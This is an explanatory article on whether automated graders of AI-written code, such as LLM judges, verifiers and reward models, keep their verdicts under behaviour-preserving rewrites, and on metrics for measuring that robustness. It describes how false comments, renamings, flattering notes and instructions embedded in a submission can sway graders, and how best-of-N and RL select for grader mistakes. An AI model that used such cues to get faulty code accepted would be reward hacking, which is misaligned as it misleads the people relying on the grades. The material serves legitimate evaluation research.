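# Robustness of automated graders of AI-written code to adversarial rewrites

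## What grades AI-written code, and why might a rewrite change the grade?

A grader of AI-written code is any automated system that scores a program or decides whether to accept it. Language models write more code than people have time to check, so graders do much of the checking. They score coding benchmarks, select one program from several attempts, and supply the reward used to train models. Some graders run the program. Others use only its text, which is a problem because the same program can be written in many ways. A programmer can rename a variable, add a comment or swap one kind of loop for another without changing the output on any input. Such an edit is a *behaviour-preserving rewrite*, or "rewrite" for short. It shouldn't change a grade for correctness, because it doesn't affect whether the program is correct.

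Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model answers with this Python function:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function should return the largest number in a list, but it fails whenever every number is negative because the running maximum starts at zero instead of at the first element, `numbers[0]`. It correctly returns 8 for [3, 8, 5] but returns 0 for [-4, -2]. Otherwise, the code looks like the textbook solution.

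### What each grader works from

A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program's *pass rate* is the share of test cases it passes, though many systems count only a perfect score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes one such system. A model works on feature requests and bug reports in real open-source repositories, and an attempt earns the reward only if every hidden test passes in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

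Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. The buggy `largest` passes any suite in which every list contains a positive number. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses this gap by replacing tests with a formal program verifier, a tool that checks whether a program meets a mathematical specification on all inputs. (The trained verifiers described below share the name but are not proof tools.) Tests can also reject correct fixes. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) say in *SWE-RM* that tests from real repositories are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue being fixed.

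Another method compares the program's text with a trusted reference solution. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for how closely its patch resembled the one that human developers had merged. A badly formatted answer received −1, and any other answer received a score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python text-matching routine. Computing the reward did not involve running any of the model's code. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, though with 500 attempts per issue and tests to help choose among them.

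Still, resemblance is a poor measure of correctness. If the reference for the list task is the same loop starting from `numbers[0]`, the buggy `largest` differs from it by a few characters and scores close to 1, while the correct one-line answer `return max(numbers)` scores far lower. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that textual similarity tended to be an unreliable guide for training when it fell below 0.5, but a language model's score for similarity of meaning stayed useful.

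A *judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) study the simplest setup, in which the judge receives the task description and the program, without tests or a reference solution, and returns a verdict. People use judges partly for convenience. In *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies of judges in software engineering, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that tests are hard to write for some programs, such as web scrapers or code that trains an AI model. Judges can also assess qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability. Some judges have tools that let them run code, but others grade from the text alone.

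A *verifier* is a model with special training in telling correct code from incorrect code without running it. Execution still matters, only earlier. Researchers run a large stock of programs, record which ones pass, and train the model to predict that outcome from the text. The verifier that Shum and colleagues built takes in the full record of a coding agent's work and outputs YES or NO. Its score is the weight on YES:

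r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n))

Here l_y and l_n are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, so r lies between 0 and 1. The verifier does not run any code when it grades a new program.

A *reward model* outputs a score that people use to train another model or to select among its answers. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained one on pairs of programs for the same problem q, where c⁺ passed every test and c⁻ failed at least one. The model gives each program a number r(q, c), and training pushes up the probability of ranking the pair correctly:

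P(c⁺ beats c⁻) = σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two scores is what matters. The categories overlap, and Shum and colleagues use "verifier" and "reward model" interchangeably. Roughly, "verifier" describes what a model has learned, and "reward model" describes what its score is used for. Zhu and colleagues also warn that, unlike tests, a model working from text alone may give a high score to plausible code that is syntactically broken. They propose parsing each program first and awarding zero if the parse fails.

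Some graders score code without running it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends execution as the main signal wherever a program can run and tests exist. Often one of those conditions isn't met. For example, the code may be a fragment, or the repository may lack a working environment. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on code repairs where most tasks had no such environment, so a language model scored the repairs instead. Grading without execution can also be faster. Zhu and colleagues report that their reward model performs about as well as methods that generate and run tests, with a tenth of the delay.

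Even good tests cannot rank two programs that both pass. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues at Xiaomi (2026) used tests to determine which attempts succeeded, then had a model-based grader rank the successful ones. The grader looks for faults such as unnecessary changes and side effects, and it can run its own checks. So a grader that works largely from text can affect the reward even where tests exist.

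### Scores, comparisons and choices

He et al. distinguish *pointwise* grading, which scores one program by itself, from *pairwise* grading, which picks the better of two, and *listwise* grading, which ranks several or picks the best. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tests verifiers on lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which is fully correct. A random pick is right about 32% of the time on these lists and 50% of the time on pairs, so accuracies from the two formats are not comparable.

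Benchmarks use grades to measure how good a model is, so a wrong grade makes that measurement wrong. *SWE Atlas* (2026) combines several graders to evaluate test writing. To get credit, the agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail when an empty stub replaces the relevant part. A judge then checks the submission against a rubric, and the submission must also meet the mandatory criteria.

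In *Best-of-N*, a model generates N candidate answers and the grader's top choice becomes the final answer. This can improve results substantially without changing the model. Shum and colleagues used it to raise one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely.

A grader that suits one of these uses may not suit another. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that were nearly equal at picking the best candidate, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. When used to supply rewards for training, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Picking the best candidate depends only on which one scores highest, while training uses the scores of all the attempts, including failures. The verifier that caused the collapse was worse at separating good attempts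 from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores predicted the chance of success less reliably.

### Two rewrites of the same bug

Here is `largest` with its two local variables renamed:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    kqz = 0
    for w in numbers:
        if w > kqz:
            kqz = w
    return kqz
```

And here it is with the original names and a comment:

```python
def largest(numbers):
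    # Returns the largest value in any non-empty list.
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The comment is false. All three versions return 0 for [-4, -2], and they agree on every other input too. To the machinery that runs Python they are the same program. The Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* chapter explains that the syntax ignores comments, with one odd exception: a comment in the first two lines can declare the file's character encoding. A local variable's name is an arbitrary symbol, and any other name will do as long as the programmer changes every occurrence and avoids a clash. (Layout is not always so free. Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to the loop.)

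A language model reads names and comments in the same stream of text as the operators, and it has learned from code in which they are usually accurate. *NatGen* (2022) describes source code as having a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, and a natural channel of names and comments, which people use. Relying on the natural channel is often sensible, because a function called `largest` usually does return the largest thing, and human programmers use such clues too. This reliance becomes a problem when the names and comments contradict the formal channel or carry little information.

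Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how names affect a model's ability to predict a program's output, a task for which names should be irrelevant. They replaced the identifiers and left the structure unchanged. First-try accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. The second benchmark consists of contest programs whose original names were mostly one or two letters long. The researchers suggest that names help a model retrieve solutions it has memorised, which would account for the drop even where the names carry little meaning.

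In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated ones. The models' answers got worse and often moved towards what the borrowed names suggested, which is harder to explain as general confusion over strange-looking code. Names mattered less when the answer was plain from the nearby code. The larger models in that study, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, are now old, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect today. Neither study asked models to judge whether code was correct. Moon and colleagues did, and superficial changes affected every judge they tested.

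### Invariance and the two kinds of error

Write f for the grader, x for a program and T for a rewrite, and hold the task fixed. The grader has *invariance* under T if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every program x. A test suite comes close to having this by construction, because it responds to what the program outputs and the rewrite leaves that alone. (A rewrite that slows the program past a time limit is an exception.) Similarity to a reference plainly lacks it, since renaming the variables in a perfect copy of the reference lowers the score. For judges, verifiers and reward models only measurement can tell.

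The equation is stricter when f returns a score than when it returns a verdict. Suppose a verifier gives `largest` a score of 0.30 and the commented version 0.45. With a pass mark of 0.5, both are judged incorrect, so the verdict is invariant although the score is not. Best-of-N has no pass mark and picks the program with the highest score, so if a correct rival scored 0.40, the false comment would make the buggy program win.

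A grader can also be consistent across rewrites without being correct. A test suite with no all-negative lists accepts all three versions of `largest`, so its verdicts are consistent but all wrong. But a rewrite cannot change whether a program is correct, so if a grader accepts one version and rejects another, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if we don't know which.

A grader commits a *false acceptance* when it passes incorrect code and a *false rejection* when it fails correct code. `largest` is incorrect whatever its variables are called, so accepting it is always a false acceptance. Starting from `numbers[0]` repairs the function. If the variables are then renamed again and a grader marks the repaired version wrong because `kqz` looks like gibberish, that is a false rejection. LLM judges also make mistakes on code that hasn't been rewritten. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge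 for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, frequently misjudged the correctness of Java and Python functions. That model is several generations old, but the result is a reason to measure a grader's ordinary error rate before attributing errors to rewrites.

All of this applies to grades for correctness. The Xiaomi grader also rewards consistency with a codebase's conventions, so it would be right to mark `kqz` down.

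A submission may also contain instructions addressed to the grader. That is a different failure, because the grader then follows the material it should be assessing. Rewrites contain no such instructions, and most are not attempts to influence the grade. Two programmers, or two models, will name and lay out the same algorithm differently. Even the false comment on `largest` could be an honest description of what its author meant the code to do. It is different when someone tries many versions and submits the one that scores best. The text may be identical to one that arose by accident, but selecting for high scores also selects for the grader's mistakes, so a grader that copes with ordinary variation in style may still fail on the chosen version. This selection can happen without anyone intending to deceive the grader, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour whatever scores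 well.

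## Which rewrites leave a program's behaviour unchanged?

A changed verdict counts against a grader only if the program still does what it did before. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) require the old and new versions to return the same value or raise the same exception on every possible input, and to have the same effects on the outside world, such as printed text. If one version halts on an input, the other must halt too.

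Published lists of rewrites often include edits that can change a program's behaviour. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) review 45 studies that used rewrites to test code models. Their catalogue includes adding print statements, because they consider the printed text irrelevant to the program's logic. But programming contests usually judge a program by what it prints, so this edit would make a correct entry fail. Another item replaces `b = -10` with `b = b - 10`, which gives the same result only if `b` was zero beforehand. An edit that changes behaviour is called a *mutation*, and a grader may be right to score the edited program differently.

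### Names, comments and layout

Renaming is the most common family, used in 86.5% of the studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed. The new name must not clash with one already in use:

```python
def spread(numbers):
    top = max(numbers)
    return top - min(numbers)
```

Renaming the variable `top` to `high` in the line `top = max(numbers)` is safe, but renaming it to `max` produces `max = max(numbers)`, which crashes the function. In Python, assigning to a name anywhere in a function makes it local to the whole function, so the `max` on the right now refers to a variable that has no value yet.

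The renaming tool that Mahmud and colleagues built rejects any new name that already appears in the file. It also does not rename functions, parameters, loop variables or any variable assigned more than once. These restrictions make the tool safer but limit the variety of its rewrites. For example, it could not rename anything in the `largest` function from the previous section.

Edits to comments appear in fewer than one in ten of the reviewed studies. They are usually safe, as are most changes of layout:

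```python
if total > limit:
    total = limit  # apply the cap
    capped = True
```

Deleting the comment or indenting both inner lines by the same extra amount doesn't change what the program does, but moving the last line back to the margin makes the program set `capped` to true every time. Python also has docstrings, descriptions placed at the top of a function. They look like comments, but a program can read its own docstrings, for example to print a help page, so deleting one may change the output.

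Minification strips out comments and spare whitespace and shortens names, usually to make files smaller. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, mention it as one of the changes that code undergoes in practice. Here is `largest` after minification:

```python
def largest(a):
 b=0
 for c in a:
  if c>b:b=c
 return b
```

After minification renames the parameter `numbers`, the call `largest([3, 8, 5])` still returns 8, but `largest(numbers=[3, 8, 5])` raises an error. The minification therefore preserves behaviour only if the rest of the program never passes this argument by name.

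### Unused code

Nearly two thirds of the reviewed studies inserted code that never runs or whose result nothing uses. Suppose `pi` has a value elsewhere in the file:

```python
def area(r):
    if False:
        unused = 0
    return pi * r * r
```

The inner line never runs, and the function works as before. If the inserted line were `pi = 0`, it still would never run, but the function would crash because the assignment would make `pi` a local variable that never receives a value.

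A rewrite can also change the behaviour of a program that inspects itself. If a Python function returns `locals()`, a dictionary of its own local variables, adding an unused variable to the function adds an entry to the result. Mahmud and colleagues' tool skips functions that inspect their local variables and does not add methods to classes that control their own contents.

### Operators, loops and branches

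Replacing `a < b` with `b > a` is safe for ordinary numbers, and so is swapping the two sides of an addition. Swapping the sides can change the result for strings, since `"ab" + "cd"` gives `"abcd"` but `"cd" + "ab"` gives `"cdab"`. Python code often doesn't state the types of its variables, so Mahmud and colleagues' tool tries to infer them and makes no swap if it can't.

A less obvious case is `x += e`, which looks like shorthand for `x = x + e`. With numbers it is. With lists, the two can differ:

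```python
a = [1, 2]
b = a
a += [3]      # b is now [1, 2, 3]
```

```python
a = [1, 2]
b = a
a = a + [3]   # b is still [1, 2]
```

In both programs, `a` and `b` start as two names for one list. The `+=` version extends that list, so the change is visible through either name. The other version builds a new list and assigns it to `a`, while `b` still refers to the old one.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote six rewriting rules for a training experiment in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, and one of them makes this replacement. They apply it only to numeric variables in C and C++, but everywhere in Python, where they call it a heuristic, reasoning that their data consists mostly of competition programs doing arithmetic. They expect few programs to be affected but haven't measured how many. Another rule turns `x++` into `x += 1`, but only where nothing uses the result,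 because in `y = x++`, `y` receives the old value of `x`.

Loop conversion has a well-known trap. This C++ loop adds up the numbers from 0 to 4, leaving out 2:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    total += i;
}
```

The obvious conversion moves the increment to the end of the body:

```cpp
int i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    total += i;
    i++;
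}
```

The first loop adds 8 to the total, but the second never finishes because when `i` reaches 2, `continue` jumps back to the top and skips the increment, so `i` stays at 2. The C++ standard's chapter on statements, *8 Statements*, defines a for-loop as equivalent to a while-loop except for this behaviour of `continue`. He, Xu and colleagues' rule therefore excludes any for-loop that contains `continue`.

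The conversion above has a second flaw. In the for-loop, `i` disappears when the loop ends, but in the conversion it survives and may clash with another `i` further down. Putting braces around the whole conversion solves this, and the standard's own version includes them. A rewrite can also make a variable disappear too early. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) describes a published rewrite that moved a variable's declaration into the first of two loops, so the variable no longer existed in the second loop, which also used it.

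A Python for-loop takes items from a collection, so it has no increment that a rewrite could misplace. Mahmud and colleagues convert it to a `while True` loop that fetches the next item at the top and stops when none remain. `continue` still works correctly in this version because it jumps to the top, where the loop fetches the next item.

Branch reversal negates a condition and swaps the two outcomes:

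```python
if a or b:
    accept()
else:
    reject()
```

```python
if not (a or b):
    reject()
else:
    accept()
```

The second program needs the parentheses because Python parses `not a or b` as `(not a) or b`. Without them, the program would reject when both conditions are true. Negating a comparison by changing its operator can also change the program's behaviour. For most numbers, `x >= y` is the opposite of `x < y`, but if either value is the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"), both comparisons are false. Writing `not (x < y)` avoids the problem.

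Finally, a rewrite can reorder statements that don't depend on each other. Dependence isn't always visible in the variable names:

```python
first = stack.pop()
second = stack.pop()
```

Swapping two statements leaves a program's behaviour unchanged if neither statement changes anything that the other reads or changes, including files and the screen. Two lines that each remove an item from the same stack and store it in a different variable fail this condition. Neither line mentions the other's variable, but swapping the lines also swaps the stored values. Two print statements also fail, even if they have no variables in common, because both write to the screen.

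### Free rewriting by a language model

A language model can go beyond fixed rules and restructure a whole program. It might reduce `largest` to the single line `return max([0] + numbers)`, which gives the same result as the original loop for any list of numbers, including the wrong answer of 0 for [-4, -2]. But a model asked to tidy the function might well write `return max(numbers)` instead. This changes the function's behaviour by fixing the bug, so a grader that rejected the original would be right to accept this version.

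In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up working Python programs, and to return the code unchanged if they saw no safe improvement. They compared each result with the original using differential fuzzing, in which a tool generated 1,000 or 2,000 inputs, ran both versions on each, and counted the pair as different at the first mismatch.

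Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and didn't run too long, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original program. The rate ranged from about 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. All six models are well behind today's best, so the rates for current systems are probably lower. The more lasting result is that the test suites that came with the programs passed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites. Having more tests didn't obviously help, since a collection with 21 tests per problem and another with three each missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites.

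These figures give a rough estimate of how many faulty rewrites pass a test filter. If the 2,605 rewrites with no detected difference all passed their tests, the filter would have accepted 2,807 rewrites, of which 202 (about 7%) were faulty. An experiment that treated every accepted rewrite as harmless would sometimes penalise a grader for noticing a real bug.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, used this kind of filter in training. They wanted a model to get better at editing code, so they first had it practise writing different versions of a program that behave the same. For an original program C and a new version C′, the reward was

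R = α · [C′ compiles] + β · [C′ gives the same outputs as C on the tests U]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and α and β set the weights. An exact copy would earn full marks, so the researchers rejected copies. They allowed small changes, such as new names or comments, because even these might help the model learn what a program does.

The second bracket covers only the inputs in U. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee equivalence, and that tests with low coverage could teach the model to preserve only part of a program's behaviour. One of their examples shows how tests can miss a difference. A function sent a prompt to several language models one after another and returned the replies in the same order. The task was to make the calls run in parallel. A direct attempt collected the replies as they arrived, so the third reply might not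 come from the third model. With SemRep, the model first reorganised the code without changing its behaviour, then ran the calls in parallel while keeping the order. Both versions would return the same result in a test with only one model in the list.

A language model can also write a tool that does the rewriting, instead of rewriting each program itself. Hooda and colleagues had a model invent 20 new kinds of rewrite and write a tool for each. They ran each tool on 1,000 programs. Depending on the tool, between 11 and 840 programs were changed and still passed their unit tests. People can read such a tool and look for missing preconditions, which is harder when a model rewrites every program afresh. However, Hooda and colleagues still relied on tests to check that the programs' behaviour was unchanged.

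### Why can't a program decide equivalence?

Better tests catch more faulty rewrites, but no checker can correctly decide in every case whether two programs behave the same. Hooda and colleagues note that program equivalence is undecidable, which follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953.

The argument is short. Suppose somebody had written `same(p, q)`, which always finished and always said correctly whether two functions behave alike. Choose any program and any data for it, and define:

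```python
def p(x):
    run(program, data)
    return 0

def q(x):
    return 0
```

Here `run` executes the chosen program on the chosen data and discards its output and any errors. If the program stops, `p` returns 0 for every `x`, just as `q` does. If it runs forever, `p` never returns. So `same(p, q)` would determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case, so `same` cannot exist.

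A checker can prove some pairs of programs equivalent, find a counterexample for others and return no answer for the rest. It can also try every input when there are few of them, but a function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

### Rules, tests and human checks

Most researchers avoid the general problem by editing the original program only with rules that come with an argument for why behaviour stays the same. If each rule preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them. The same rules can also bring differently written programs into one standard form before grading.

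The preconditions are hard to check, especially in large projects. Mahmud and colleagues point out that a short function is fairly easy to rewrite safely because everything relevant is in view. In a repository, a name may come from another file, and a class may define its own meaning for `+`. One rewritten version can also involve thousands of edits. As a hypothetical example, a rule that goes wrong at one place in 10,000 would have a 39% chance of causing at least one error across 5,000 edits. Their tool therefore skips any edit it can't establish is safe.

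They also tested their 14 rules one at a time, applying each wherever it fitted in three Python projects. All 42,971 tests gave the same results as before. This is good evidence that the rules preserve behaviour, but they acknowledge that it isn't proof, because it covers only what the tests exercise. They relied on this result in their main experiment and did not recheck every rewritten repository.

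Human inspection suggests that published rules are less reliable than their names imply. Hort and colleagues found 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving rewrites in 28 publications and tried 39 of them on C and C++ functions. They examined up to 20 results for each and rejected 23 of the 39, including all those from *NatGen*, for changing a function's behaviour.

One bad result was enough to reject a rule, so most of the rewritten functions may still have been correct. Some rules also came from projects with different data. One renaming tool, for example, hadn't been designed for functions containing assembly code. The 16 rules that passed may have problems too, since 20 examples can easily miss a rare fault. The result is a good reason to check borrowed rules on the programs they will be applied to. *DIFUZZI* (2026) makes part of that work easier by automating differential fuzzing, which needs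 no existing tests.

### When should the grade stay the same?

Even a rewrite that preserves behaviour can reasonably change some grades. Renaming `best` to `kqz` should not change a correctness score, but it may fairly lower a readability score, and the minified version should probably lower it further. `max([0] + numbers)` gives the same answers as the loop but first makes a copy of the list, which a grader of memory use could reasonably penalise.

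If a grader gives one overall score for correctness and style, a drop after a renaming could be a fair judgement about style or a mistake about correctness, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Asking for separate scores avoids this ambiguity.

Some outputs should change along with the program. Suppose a grader rejects `largest` and explains that `best` on line 2 starts at zero. If the variable becomes `kqz`, the explanation should mention `kqz`. If somebody inserts a comment above that line, the explanation should refer to line 3. The verdict should be invariant, but the explanation should be *equivariant*, meaning that it changes in a way that matches the rewrite. He, Xu and colleagues give the general condition:

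g(T(x)) = M_T(g(x))

Here g(x) is the output for program x, T is the rewrite, and M_T is the matching change to the output. For the renaming, M_T replaces `best` with `kqz` in the explanation. Invariance is the special case in which M_T changes nothing. He, Xu and colleagues consider invariance appropriate only for tasks whose output should stay the same after a rewrite, such as deciding which problem a program solves. A model that writes code needs to be equivariant, because it should keep using the names already in the code.

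For prose answers, the counterpart of a rewrite is a paraphrase or a change of layout, but nobody can check that two paragraphs are equivalent by running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. "The treatment helped most patients" and "Most patients improved after the treatment" sound alike, but only the first means that the treatment caused the improvement. A program can check that two answers end with the same number, but a person or another language model has to check that the reasoning means the same thing. A model used for this check may be misled by the same changes of wording as the grader being tested.

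## How is a grader's robustness measured?

The basic experiment is to grade a program, rewrite it, grade it again and compare the results. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Asgari and colleagues give the example of a program that computes sines. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester who gets different answers for x and π − x has found a fault without knowing the correct answer. Similarly, a changed verdict shows that the grader made a mistake, even if the tester doesn't know the correct verdict. Researchers can turn these comparisons into a number in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same grader.

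### Accuracy changes and flips

Suppose there are n programs. Let yᵢ be 1 if program xᵢ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let f(xᵢ) be 1 if the grader accepts the program and 0 if it rejects it. The most familiar measure is the change in accuracy after a rewrite T:

ΔAcc = (1/n) Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ] − (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The flip rate ignores yᵢ and compares the two verdicts directly:

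flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Say a grader judges 100 programs as correct or incorrect and gets 70 right. After a rewrite, 10 of its right verdicts become wrong and 10 of its wrong verdicts become right. Accuracy is still 70%, so ΔAcc is zero, but the flip rate is 20%.

Calculating the accuracy change separately for correct and incorrect programs can reveal shifts that overall accuracy hides. Suppose a grader judges 50 correct and 50 incorrect programs and gets 35 right in each group. A rewrite then adds a flattering comment to every program, which flips ten verdicts in each group from rejection to acceptance. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on correct programs and falls from 70% to 50% on incorrect ones. Overall accuracy stays at 70%, although the grader has become much more lenient. Even the separate figures can miss flips, because gains and losses can cancel within a group.

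*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models that write checks for hardware designs. After one type of rewrite, a model's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.4 to a rise of 2.9, so the result is consistent with no change. But 10.7% of the individual results flipped. The task was generation, not grading, but a grader's accuracy can also stay about the same while its individual verdicts change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

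For graders that return a score s, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) measures how far the scores move:

MAD = (1/n) Σ |s(T(xᵢ)) − s(xᵢ)|

Without the absolute value, rises would cancel falls. Averaging the absolute accuracy changes across several rewrite families also gives a mean absolute deviation, but this version misses flips that cancel within a family, so a paper needs to give its formula. Asgari and colleagues recommend exact formulas for every metric, along with some measure of uncertainty.

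### The worst case

An average over rewrites describes what happens when nobody is choosing among them. Worst-case accuracy counts a program only if the grader judges every version in a set S correctly:

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σ min over T in S of 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

The set S normally includes the original program. If a grader judges five versions of each of 100 programs and makes 20 mistakes on every version, its average accuracy is 80%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 80% if it misjudges the same 20 programs each time, but zero if it misjudges a different 20 in each version. Adding rewrites to S can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so results from different sets are not comparable.

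The attack success rate looks only at programs that the grader judged correctly to begin with, and gives the share for which a search finds a rewrite that makes the verdict wrong:

attack success rate = (programs judged correctly at first, then misjudged after some rewrite) / (programs judged correctly at first)

If the search tries every rewrite in S, worst-case accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times (1 − attack success rate). For example, with 80% ordinary accuracy and a 25% attack success rate, worst-case accuracy is 60%. A search that stops early gives a lower success rate, which makes the grader look more robust than it is. Someone trying to get bad code accepted cares about the success rate on incorrect programs, and combining it with the rate on correct programs obscures that number.

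### Graders that put programs in order

Where the grader ranks candidates, Kendall's tau compares two orderings by looking at every pair of candidates. If C pairs appear in the same order in both rankings and D pairs appear in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Four candidates form six pairs. If a rewrite makes the top two swap places, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Swapping the bottom two gives the same value, although only the first swap changes the winner in Best-of-N. A study of Best-of-N should therefore also report how often the top choice changes.

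Ties are common in practice. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that when judges rate prose answers on a fixed scale, the ratings bunch near the top and often tie. A variant called tau-b adjusts for this:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

X is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y the number tied only in the second.

*CodeJudge* (2024) uses tau to measure how well a grader's scores agree with actual correctness. On APPS, a set of programming problems, seven automatic metrics that compare text with a reference, such as BLEU and CodeBLEU, had values between about 0.05 and 0.25. A robustness study instead uses tau to compare a grader's rankings before and after a rewrite. Any of those weak metrics could have a tau of 1 in that comparison if the rewrite didn't change its ranking.

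### Would the verdict have changed anyway?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same program. Repeated runs sometimes disagree even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove this randomness. A verdict that changes after a rewrite may therefore have changed without it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that decide whether text breaks a safety policy, and rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, and 6.8% when nothing had been rewritten. After subtracting this baseline, the overall effect was 1.1% and not statistically significant. For three other models the effect remained, at 3.5% to 7.6%.

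If a judge accepts a program with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is 18%, so a study that runs the judge once per version could report an 18% flip rate for a rewrite that doesn't change the judge's chance of accepting the program.

Subtracting the baseline can also hide a real effect. Suppose a judge accepts the original half the time and the rewritten version 90% of the time. A run on the original and a run on the rewrite will disagree 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50% of the time. Two runs on the original also disagree 50% of the time, so the subtraction gives zero, even though the rewrite raised the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points.

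A better method is to run each version many times and compare the rates. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) did this for models that fix bugs. It prompted each model ten times with the original function and ten times with the rewritten one, each time in a fresh session, and subtracted one success rate from the other. Ten runs give only a rough rate for a single program, but the errors largely average out over many programs.

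### What happens when only the prompt changes?

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured graders' consistency across repeated runs and the effect of irrelevant cues. They changed only the text around the code, so their interventions are not strictly rewrites. Still, a correctness verdict should not depend on a note about who wrote the code any more than on a variable's name.

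The study used 5,352 pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, each with one good answer and one bad one. In the 2,103 pairs for code generation and the 2,409 for code repair, the good answer had passed all its tests. In the other 840 pairs, for test generation, the judge was given a problem and two proposed test cases and had to pick the one with the right expected output. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model of unspecified version. The prompt instructed each judge to write its own solution first, compare both answers with it, and then choose A or B.

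The study covers twelve possible biases. One is order, which the researchers tested on the Qwen models by showing each pair of answers in both orders. For each of the other eleven, they added a note contrasting answer A, shown first, with answer B. One note attributed A to the well-known model AlphaCode2 and B to an anonymised system. Others described A as a refined revision, as longer, as confident in tone, or as written in a style that 90% of developers preferred. The wording of each note stayed the same regardless of what the answers contained.

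Before adding any notes, the researchers ran each judge twice on the same prompts. Repeat consistency is the share of pairs for which it made the same choice both times:

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85.07% | 92.60% | 69.94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.60% | 91.41% | 70.56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.57% | 65.75% | 50.36% |

On test generation, the smallest judge's repeated verdicts on the same pair matched no more often than chance, which is half the time. Even GPT's verdicts changed on about 30% of those pairs.

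The notes strongly affected Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices. In code generation without a note, it chose the right answer 60.99% of the time when that answer came first and 44.27% when it came second. When the note described the first answer as confident and the second as hesitant, the figures became 92.56% and 8.44%, because the judge was mostly choosing whichever answer the note praised. The average over the two orders fell only from 52.6% to 50.5%, so reporting only that average would hide almost the whole effect.

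The same note gave the judge a simple cue to follow every time, which raised its repeat consistency from 58.57% to 86.12% but did not make it more accurate.

GPT was a stronger judge, with accuracies of 79.98%, 82.93% and 77.46% on the three tasks without a note. On test generation, the note crediting the first answer to AlphaCode2 cut its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. With 840 pairs, random variation in each accuracy would typically be a point or two, so a 15-point fall is hard to explain by chance. The paper's introduction attributes this fall to a note about formatting and trivia, but the results table gives 60.96% for that note.

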